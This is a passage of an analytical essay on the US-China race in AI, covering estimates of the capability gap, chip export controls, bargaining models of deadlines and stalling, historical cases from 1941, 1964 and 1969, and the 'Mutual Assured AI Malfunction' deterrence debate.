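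Spare computing power therefore matters for catching up as well as for leading. A government can add to it by building data centres or renting chips abroad, and the rival's engineers can get more out of the computing power they already have. Chinese companies have been good at this. DW, the German broadcaster, describes how American limits on chip sales pushed them towards openly available models that are "good enough" rather than the best. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

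### What widens a lead

Chip controls hinder most of these methods because a rival needs chips to train its own models, distil others and run stolen ones. Chinese companies had been using American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

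A shortage of chips could also make a rival release new models less often, which would raise its average lag even if each model is as good as before. If a rival is four months behind when it releases a model and releases its next one six months later, its lag grows from four months to ten before dropping back, and averages seven. If the releases are a year apart, its lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten. China has several leading laboratories that release models at different times, so its overall lag should vary less than this.

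The leader can also widen its lead by automating research. Ord gives early examples, such as AI that helps write code for new AI systems, and notes that leading companies increasingly talk about having one system do more of the work to build the next. He expects this to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

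Withholding models has a similar effect, because the rival can neither distil them nor find out how good they are.

### Where the gap stood in late 2026

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In spring 2026, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two countries may have narrowed.

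CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from the statistics of school exams, in which each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>). Fitting this formula to thousands of results gives every model a score, and the lag is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, while the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

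The gap looks very different from one test to the next.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Judged on mathematics alone, the race looks level, which may be why some widely quoted estimates of the gap are so small. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the difference between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 percent, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed. Nobody can convert a difference of a few percent into months of lead or into power without knowing how hard the last few points are to gain. On the science questions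 in the table, the scores are six points apart, but DeepSeek V4 makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. However, CAISI is an agency of the leading government. The difference between the estimates matters more when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as its rival with a two-month lag and 1.6 times with an eight-month lag. If it doubles every three months, those ratios are 1.6 and 6.3.

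Much the same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two recent models from the American company Anthropic. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached the same conclusion about hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute estimated leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, against 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

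Chinese public statements mostly describe China as having nearly caught up. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, put China 3 to 12 months behind in a report that appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The Chinese editors introduced it by calling their country one of the world's leaders in AI, and warned readers that the report reflected American projections, not objective fact. Chinese companies seeking investment and customers also have good reason to sound confident in public, so an American official who relied only on public statements might expect the lead to disappear sooner than Chinese engineers do.

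### From a capable model to usable power

A better model makes a state stronger only after manufacturing, testing and training, which take time. For example, according to the report in Huxiu, leading Chinese models were within 5 to 10 percentage points of American ones on a software test and could already support intelligence analysis and military planning. But China's forces had not deployed them widely, because the models used too much energy and responded too slowly.

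The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Brundage, assumes that once AI outperforms people across a broad range of tasks, major economies and militaries will still need more than a few years to integrate it. Fearon adds that the largest military gains may come from making the arms industry far more productive. That would depend on reorganising companies and ministries, which he sees as a test of government more than of AI. Brundage expects slow procurement and caution to delay military adoption for a while, but thinks competition will make the delay intolerable.

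These delays can change which side is ahead. If the rival is *L* months behind in models, and the leader needs *F*<sub>L</sub> months to turn a model into usable power while the rival needs *F*<sub>R</sub>, the rival is *L* + *F*<sub>R</sub> − *F*<sub>L</sub> months behind in usable power. For example, a rival six months behind in models is also six months behind in power if both sides need two years. If the leader needs two years but the rival needs only 18 months, they are level, and if the rival needs only a year, it is six months ahead.

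China might be faster than the United States at putting AI to use in some fields. The Next Web reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, but that China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate and led in energy infrastructure. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let the United States win the race to advanced AI if they expect to use it more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. But robots and power stations are only part of what an army needs, and nobody has yet measured how long either country would take to put advanced AI to use.

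Cyber operations are the main exception, since a government can use a new hacking model almost as soon as it has one. After a sudden acceleration, the leader's cyber capabilities would pull ahead long before its ships and missiles did. Suppose the doubling time for AI capability fell from twelve months to three a year ago, and the rival stayed six months behind. The leader's cyber operations would already use AI four times as capable as the rival's, while weapons that take two years to field would still reflect a ratio of 1.4. The rival would have some warning that the leader's weapons were going to pull ahead too, and might feel it had to act before they did.

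### What rivals can see

The lag in published models is the part of an AI lead that is easiest to observe, but it is also the least informative about power. To forecast a shift in the lead, a government would also need to know what its opponent had not released, whether the doubling time was shrinking, and how long each side would take to field what it had. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how dangerous not knowing these things is and whether faster progress would make the problem better or worse.

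The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which everyone expects transformative AI but doesn't know how close the others are. Because AI is so hard to measure, states assume the worst. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather see AI advance quickly and in the open, so that governments can agree on what it does. Mature AI might then help them predict how an opponent would interpret a move, which could prevent some crises from escalating.

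She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. She accepts that each state has a reason to hide its progress while the others disclose theirs, and that authoritarian governments or any state hoping for a temporary edge may resist exposure. She proposes partial measures such as tracking computing power and energy use.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union needed years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to reach a fairly stable balance, but advances in AI could transform a military situation within weeks or months. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. A government that believes an opponent is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may feel compelled to strike on incomplete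 information. Competition also leaves less time to check models. Companies that once held models back for many months now describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks.

He expects rivals to be able to judge each other's capabilities moderately well. They can estimate how many chips the other side has, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. They have much more trouble finding out who is actually using a data centre abroad, what the computers are doing, and which improvements in method are getting more out of each chip. Automated research would speed up progress mainly through such improvements in method, so satellites would be unlikely to detect the acceleration.

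Mueller argues that the actual pace of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. He also stresses that fear alone does not cause a war, because the frightened government must still conclude that attacking would leave it better off. The leading state can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down or by changing its rival's expectations, for instance by reassuring it or making an attack look futile.

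Events in July 2026 support Mueller's emphasis on belief. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models in a comparison of how well they built web pages and other user interfaces. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 still trailed American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The assessment was preliminary and drew on few tests, but hacking ability is much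 more relevant to coercive power than web design is.

The July episode also gives Kreps some support, because two governments were able to test the model and correct the first impression within a week. They could do this only because Moonshot had made the model available. Neither side can test a model that the other keeps to itself. If automated research speeds up progress but also gives a leader more reason to withhold its best models, there would be less of the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

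## When the rival expects to catch up

A rival that expects to catch up with the leader can hope for better terms later, but if it waits, the leader may impose its penalty first.

### When stalling pays

Suppose the leader demands lasting limits on the rival's military AI and gives it a year to accept them. On an invented scale, conceding now would cost the rival 40. If the rival uses the year to catch up, it can then bargain for milder limits that cost it only 20. If the leader enforces the deadline instead, the rival loses 80. Let *h* be the chance of enforcement as the rival sees it. On average, stalling costs the rival

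20(1 − *h*) + 80*h* = 20 + 60*h*.

Stalling would lose the rival less on average than the 40 it would lose by conceding whenever *h*, the chance of enforcement, is below one third. A rival that put this chance at 30 percent would still stall, because it would lose 38 on average. At 40 percent, it would lose 44 on average by stalling, so it would do better to concede.

If the rival did not expect to catch up, settling later would also cost it 40, so even a small chance of enforcement would be enough reason to concede at once. In general, if conceding costs *C* now and *L* later, and enforcement costs *P*, the rival stalls when the chance of enforcement, *h*, is below (*C* − *L*)/(*P* − *L*). The table shows how this threshold changes if the rival catches up at a steady pace.

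| Situation | Conceding now | Settling later | Enforcement | Rival stalls if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 20 | 80 | 33% |
| Deadline of six months | 40 | 30 | 80 | 20% |
| Deadline of three months | 40 | 35 | 80 | 11% |
| Catch-up at half the speed | 40 | 30 | 80 | 20% |
| Demand half as large | 20 | 10 | 80 | 14% |
| Rival can refuse outright after a year | 40 | 0 | 80 | 50% |

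A shorter deadline helps the leader only if the rival believes the date is final. If the leader answers each missed deadline by setting another, the rival can keep catching up, though its risk accumulates. If each of four three-month deadlines has a 10 percent chance of being enforced, the chance that at least one is enforced during the year is 34 percent, which is just enough to make stalling for the whole year a bad bet.

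Halving the demand works because the penalty stays the same. If the leader also halves the penalty, the threshold goes back to one third.

The two governments may also disagree about how fast the rival is catching up. A leader that thinks the rival will make no progress would expect a 10 percent chance of enforcement to be plenty. But if the rival expects to get its costs down to 20, that threat is far too weak, and the leader may mistake the rival's delay for irrationality or bad faith. Such a disagreement is plausible, since even estimates of the present gap differ by months.

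### The leader's closing window

If the rival is right, the leader is the declining side. It can press its demands early, set short deadlines, try to prolong its lead, or attack while it still has the advantage.

Bas and Coe give a reason for the leader to press early. In their model, once the rival also has a powerful new weapon, the leader can no longer credibly threaten war, so it cannot extract concessions. But a concession made before then doesn't stop the rival from getting the weapon. The leader would still expect to decline and would want a further concession to make up for it. A rival that foresees this has more reason to resist the first demand.

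In Bas and Coe's model, the side without the weapon has some chance of acquiring it in each period. If that chance is 10 percent a year, the leader keeps its monopoly for ten years on average, and if it is 50 percent, for two. The leader's success may shorten its own lead, because the rival then knows that the weapon works and can try to steal it. For this reason, Bas and Coe assume that the rival's chance is at least as high after the leader gets the weapon as before.

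Prolonging the lead, for instance by restricting chips or withholding models, doesn't require the rival's agreement. In the example, halving the speed at which the rival catches up lowers the threshold from 33 to 20 percent. But the leader has to act well before the deadline, and it may not be able to tell whether the restrictions are working.

A leader that demands an urgent answer can encourage the rival to stall. Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that the lead will close within a year and that it will last. In a later settlement it would lose 20 in the first case and 40 in the second, or 30 on average, so it stalls if *h* is below 20 percent. Suppose also that a leader with a closing lead would demand an urgent answer 80 percent of the time, and one with a lasting lead only 30 percent of the time. After such a demand, the rival should put the chance that the lead is closing at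 73 percent. It then expects to lose about 25 in a later settlement, so it stalls if *h* is below 27 percent.

Haste may also make the threat more believable, because a leader about to lose its advantage has more reason to use it. If the rival's estimate of *h* rises from 15 to 35 percent at the same time, it concedes after all. The leader does worst if it rushes and then lets the deadline slip, because the rival then has more time and some reason to think that delay favors it.

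### China's first bomb, 1963–64

In 1963 the United States had an enormous nuclear arsenal and China had no nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy expected China to get them within a few years. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct his government's debate from declassified documents. In January, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop. The head of the arms control agency later recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities.

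*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reproduces a Joint Chiefs of Staff study from April 1963 on how to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to a nuclear attack on Chinese weapons facilities. General Curtis LeMay, who sent the study to the defense secretary, thought open force was unrealistic, partly because China might sign under pressure and then break the agreement.

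The chiefs believed that Soviet cooperation could determine whether China escalated or quickly gave in after an air strike. But Soviet officials showed no interest when Americans raised the subject in May and July 1963 and in September 1964. Khrushchev told the American envoy that having nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the main case against attacking. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. The following April he concluded that an attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. The United States might not have found all the targets, and China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or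 American bases.

Johnson did see advantages in an attack, such as removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb. George Rathjens, an arms control official who later reviewed his work, thought Johnson had given this too little weight and had underestimated the Chinese threat. In terms of the bargaining models, Johnson expected a small shift in power and thought an attack would only delay it, and either belief weakens the case for a preventive attack.

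American forecasts of when the shift would come were poor.

| Date of intelligence estimate | Expected date of China's first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| April 1962 | After 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |

China tested its bomb, which used enriched uranium, on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced uranium suitable for a bomb by January 1964, although the August estimate still described the plant as behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone, which Johnson had considered as a covert option, would have left Lanzhou running.

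On 15 September 1964 Bundy, the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA agreed that it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Lyndon Johnson approved the decision. The officials kept open the option of attacking the nuclear sites if a war began for another reason.

These officials probably did not think they had plenty of time when they held back. In the middle of that month the CIA director, who was less cautious than his analysts, told NATO allies to expect a test within sixty days. Bas and Coe explain American restraint in the 1940s partly by the belief that a Soviet bomb was far off, but that explanation does not fit 1964. The president's wish to avoid a war with China probably mattered more, as did the coming election and the prospect that an attack would delay China's program only briefly.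 Kennedy might have chosen differently. He died before Robert Johnson finished his study of an attack, and Bundy remained drawn to the idea for months afterwards.

The United States never gave China an ultimatum, so the case is evidence about how a leader acts as its window closes, not about how a target responds to a deadline. The documents suggest why a leader considering an attack might avoid issuing an ultimatum. In September 1964 an assistant secretary of state proposed hinting at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning could help China foil the attack and would give it a justification for building the bomb. After China's test, the United States tried to prolong its lead by slowing the programme with trade controls, which carried much less risk than an attack.

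### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China had a small number of nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a surprise attack could have destroyed. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and the two armies fought a larger battle there on 15 March. The Soviet government then offered border talks while hinting at a nuclear attack.

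China put off answering Soviet offers made on 29 March and 11 April. After the second, it told Moscow to "please calm down a little and do not get excited". Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, suggests that China delayed because its leaders were busy with a party congress, the crisis helped them rally support at home, and they did not expect a major war. Premier Zhou Enlai wrote on 3 April that the Soviet Union was making "an empty show of strength", which in the terms of the example means he thought *h* was very low.

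In late May China agreed to negotiate if Moscow first admitted that the existing border treaties were unequal, a condition the Soviet government had refused in 1964. On 13 June Moscow proposed talks within two to three months, but named no penalty if China refused.

The threats became believable in August. Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang on 13 August. Soviet officials began asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. One official, whom the National Security Archive identifies as a KGB officer, asked an American diplomat. On 27 August the director of the CIA told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out other governments. China ordered war preparations that day, and on 11 September Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport.

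Gerson thinks the soundings persuaded Beijing where earlier radio broadcasts had failed, because a government was unlikely to discuss such a plan with others unless it was serious. Yet he found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously considered launching a nuclear strike. *h* measures what the target believes, and Beijing probably put it far too high.

Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear compellence. The success was narrow, because the Soviet Union had pressed China only to begin negotiations. Agreeing to talk was a small concession, and it would have been no smaller a year later, so China had almost nothing to gain from further delay once it took the threat seriously. Formal talks opened on 20 October. The Soviet Union had set no date for finishing them, and the two governments took decades to reach a final agreement. According to the Hoover Institution, neither side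 gained anything meaningful over its position before the conflict.

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders thought about the Soviet Union's closing window. In September, four marshals advising the leadership wrote that China's nuclear forces were still under development and that some "adventurers" in Moscow wanted to use this opportunity to attack. This is the danger a rising side faces when it can expect to be safer later but is vulnerable until then. However, none of the reasons Gerson gives for the delay in the spring involves a hope of catching up, so the case supports the part of the calculation about enforcement better than the part about expected shifts.

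Pressure strong enough to change China's mind also badly frightened its leaders, who suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Mao left Beijing before the Soviet delegation arrived, and on 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on full alert without Mao's prior approval. This is the only time they have been on full alert. A leader that raises *h* to prevent stalling may face a rival that is ready to launch.

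### Weak threats and confident rivals

A secure nuclear arsenal may make the leader's threat too weak for any deadline to matter. If the rival estimates *h* at 5 percent, it will stall in every row of the table. In the original example, the leader would have to cut the deadline to about five weeks to stop the rival from stalling, but that would be too short to be workable if the rival needs three months to comply.

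A milder penalty is more believable but gives the rival less to fear. If the rival would lose 50 from enforcement instead of 80, it stalls unless it thinks enforcement is at least two-thirds likely. If it would lose less than 40, it stalls even when enforcement is certain. A leader facing a nuclear-armed rival therefore needs a penalty that hurts the rival more than the concession would, but that the leader would still dare to impose. Such a penalty may exist for a small demand but not for a large one. The events of 1969 offer limited reassurance, because China could not count on being able to retaliate.

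A rival confident of catching up might also avoid a crisis altogether. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China may see no need to sabotage American AI projects if it expects to follow close behind, either because progress is fairly slow or because it can steal the leading models. Such a rival might also give in to an ultimatum if it expected to win back what it had conceded. If it could throw off the limits after a year, it might lose only 15 by accepting them. It would lose 20 in a later settlement, so it would concede at once, whatever the chance of enforcement.

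Whether the rival can concede now and still catch up later depends on what the leader demands. If the leader demands a halt to the rival's AI programme, conceding ends the catch-up. A confident rival would therefore expect to lose more from that demand than from any other. Its confidence could also be mistaken if, as Delaney notes, it lacks the computing power to compete even with the same models.

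A rival that expects its weakness to be brief needs less reassurance than one that expects it to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that states that believe an American advantage will be temporary have to trust American restraint only until they catch up in AI or gain some other advantage. Suppose that 15 of the 40 that the rival would lose by conceding comes from fear of further demands during the coming year. If the leader can convincingly promise to make none in that time, the rival loses 25 by conceding and stalls only if *h* is below 8 percent. This would reduce stalling more than cutting the deadline from a year to three months. But the rival would have to trust the promise during the year when the leader has the most to gain by breaking it.

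## When the rival expects to fall further behind

A rival that expects the gap to widen gains little from extra time, because its bargaining position weakens each month. It has to either concede or escalate, depending largely on what it thinks the leader will demand next.

### Concede or escalate

This version of the stalling example changes one number. On the same invented scale, the rival still loses 40 by conceding now and 80 from enforcement. But it would lose 60 by settling next year, because by then the leader could insist on harsher terms. The rival would lose at least 60 by stalling, even if it were sure that the leader would let the deadline pass, so it should concede at once, and the leader hardly needs a threat.

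That holds only if the leader makes no further demands. A leader that keeps growing stronger can return with larger ones, and a rival that has given up its military AI will find them harder to refuse. Suppose these later demands would raise the rival's loss from 40 to 70 if it concedes now, and from 60 to 85 if it settles next year. Conceding now is still better than waiting, but the rival may look for an option better than both, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres or starting a crisis over disputed territory.

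Suppose that escalating costs the rival 50, counting retaliation, lost trade and the terms it ends up with, plus 1,000 times the risk *r* of nuclear war. The rival escalates when

50 + 1,000*r* < 70,

which means when *r* is below 2 percent. If a single concession would settle everything, the rival would never escalate, since 50 is already more than 40.

These numbers are illustrative, and no government could tell a 2 percent risk of nuclear war from a 1 or 4 percent risk. But the leader makes the same demand in both cases. The rival accepts it in one case and may risk nuclear war in the other because it expects more demands later.

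In practice the rival won't know whether the leader will make further demands. If it thinks they are as likely as not, it expects to lose 55 on average by conceding, and it escalates only if *r* is below 0.5 percent. If it thinks they are less than one-third likely, it concedes even if escalation carries no risk of nuclear war. A harsher penalty for missing the deadline doesn't change this, because the rival was not planning to stall. A promise to make no further demands would do more to persuade the rival to concede, provided the leader could not easily break it.

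A rival that intends to resist does best to resist early. Suppose the leader's defences are improving, so that the rival would lose at least 50 by escalating now but at least 90 by escalating in a year. By then it would lose less by giving in (85), so it would give in however small the risk of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival that wants to stop a leader's superintelligence project has to attack before the project succeeds. If the rival could still deter the leader afterwards, superintelligence would not have given the leader a decisive military advantage, and the attack would have been unnecessary.

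A rival that acts early has only weak evidence, so it may be responding to a false alarm. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if American AI took months or years to pull away. If American AI pulled away faster, China might not anticipate it, and if it pulled away more slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage.

### Why a growing leader might still set a deadline

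A widening lead gives the leader a reason to wait. Suppose the leader gains whatever the rival loses, so that a settlement is worth 40 to the leader today and 60 next year. If it values next year's gains 10 percent less than this year's, waiting is worth 54, which is more than the 40 it would get by pressing its demand now.

But the leader can't be sure its lead will grow by next year. The rival might steal the leader's best model or sabotage its data centres, or progress might run into a limit that lets the rival catch up. Suppose such a setback would cut the value of next year's settlement to 20. The leader should then settle now if it thinks the chance of a setback is above 39 percent, which is a high threshold. The rival might also attack while it still can. If waiting a year adds a 1 percent risk of a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000 to the leader, the threshold falls to 11 percent.

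The leader may also be demanding something that loses value with time. If it wants the rival to stop hacking its laboratories, a promise to stop next year is worth little, because the rival may have stolen the models by then.

An urgent demand can still suggest to the rival that the lead is shrinking. A leader that does expect to pull ahead could avoid some of this confusion by naming the theft or sabotage it fears and asking only for something that would prevent it. Saying nothing is also risky, because a rival that sees itself falling behind may act before the leader demands anything.

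A target that expects to fall further behind has reasons to set itself a deadline, as Japan did in 1941, so the other side may not need to impose one.

### Japan's own deadline, 1941

The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. President Roosevelt wanted to deal with Germany first and to avoid a shooting war with Japan for as long as possible, but was willing to use economic pressure. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in the summer of 1941, his government froze Japanese assets and cut off oil. Japanese planners expected their fuel to run out in about two years.

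The Japanese government responded by setting deadlines for both diplomacy and war preparations. On 6 September 1941, its leaders met before the emperor and agreed to keep negotiating while preparing for war. JACAR's *Data commentary*, from the Japanese national archive of Asian historical records, gives the end of October as the target for completing the preparations. The government would "forthwith decide upon war" if there was no prospect of winning Japan's claims through diplomacy by early October, according to a translation of the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

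Admiral Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, explained the hurry to the same conference in a speech preserved as *Appendix No 3*. He said that oil and other war materials were running down day by day, and that Japan's defensive strength was shrinking with them. In terms of the example, he was saying that waiting was Japan's worst option.

Early October passed without a settlement. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* records that Prime Minister Konoe met the foreign, army and navy ministers and the head of the planning board on 12 October. Konoe thought that a lack of firmness in Japan's proposals had perhaps made the Americans doubtful, and that the talks might still succeed if Japan dealt with this. The army minister, Tojo, saw no prospect of a settlement. JACAR also describes him pointing out that the army was already preparing for the October date, so the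 military timetable had become an argument against more diplomacy.

Konoe resigned four days later, and Tojo replaced him. A conference on 5 November gave the diplomats until the end of that month. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* dates the final decision to 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within a week. The Japanese government had let its own deadline slip by almost two months, even though it believed it was losing strength daily.

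Japan had trouble working out what would end the embargo. In an interview published as *American reaction*, the historian Akira Iriye says that Washington revealed little in August, but implied that Japan would have to leave at least southern Indochina. China became an issue only later. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the eventual terms would have required Japan to renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from both China and Indochina. To Japanese leaders, American demands could easily have seemed to be growing as Japan became less able to refuse them.

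The newspaper was reporting on a study by the defence analyst Jeffrey Record, who calls Japan a serial aggressor but also accuses the United States of "grievous miscalculation". He argues that the embargo made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before a war that was coming anyway. If he is right, the embargo was a poor way to avoid war.

The Japanese case is good evidence that a declining target may prefer an early war to a humiliating concession, even against an opponent with ten times its industrial capacity. It is weaker evidence that the embargo caused the war, because Japan had been expanding by force for a decade and might have fought the United States later anyway. If so, the embargo mostly determined when the war began.

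Japan's situation differs from an AI rivalry in two important ways. Japan did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, so its leaders could hope that a war would not destroy the country. The United States had also caused Japan's decline and could have ended it by selling oil again, whereas the side leading in AI research cannot stop its lead from widening so easily.

Chip restrictions are closer to the oil embargo, because the leader can lift them. Slowing a rival that expects to catch up makes stalling less attractive to it. But if the restrictions are severe enough to make the rival expect a permanent decline, it may escalate instead of stalling.

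### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the rival's temptation to strike early could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed, so a leader that foresees this doesn't make the bid.

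Under MAIM, the rival makes the threats. It has to deter the leader from racing, or compel it to stop once it has started. If this works, no state gets far enough ahead to make a demand that a rival could not survive.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives a probability for each, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The second assumes the first, and the third assumes both.

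| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | China could not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China fears retaliation, and there is no clear point at which to act |
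| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move its AI into hardened sites |

Multiplying the three estimates, which are one researcher's judgements, gives about 25 percent. The result would be 39 percent if each estimate were 10 points higher and 15 percent if each were 10 points lower.

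Delaney's figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, which is the path most likely to end in war. He doesn't calculate this probability himself. It comes from multiplying the 42 percent chance that his first two premises both hold by a 40 percent chance that the United States then doesn't back down. The true figure may be lower because, as Delaney points out, China would be less inclined to attack if it expected the United States to stand firm.

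Delaney lists possible acts of sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to unattributed damage to data centres, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons could be used against AI infrastructure or detonated high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks the milder actions are much more likely. They would also let China show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate a way out.

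The leader could try to avoid provoking an attack by growing in steps that are each too small to justify one. The rival used this tactic in the stalling examples, and the leader can use it here too. Delaney replies that a vague limit can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that NATO would never fire.

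*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. These are strong objections to relying on MAIM for deterrence, but they offer less reassurance that a rival won't attack, since a frightened rival might try a smaller attack without expecting it to destroy the leader's programme.

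Deterring that smaller attack could be difficult. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept a loss if its opponent lost something more valuable. If each side wrecks the other's data centres, the leader loses more, so retaliation in kind is a poor threat. The leader may also be unable to prove who was responsible for a cyberattack or a fire. Delaney notes that physical attacks on civilian AI projects fall outside accepted behaviour between states, which favours restraint. This restraint weakened a little in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

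The leader can make sabotage less attractive by making it less likely to work. Suppose the 50 in the example is an average, and the rival loses 20 if sabotage succeeds and 80 if it fails, with even odds. If the leader disperses and protects its data centres so that the chance of success falls to one in four, the average loss rises to 65. The rival then escalates only if *r* is below 0.5 percent, down from 2 percent.

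Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise this kind of resilience, and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, over winning the race. But protection takes time to build, and a rival that can see the work has one more reason to act before it is finished. Protection also weakens MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney accepts that anyone who wants MAIM to work should prefer data centres in remote places with imperfect cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch them and, if necessary, damage them without killing many people.

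### How likely a preventive attack is

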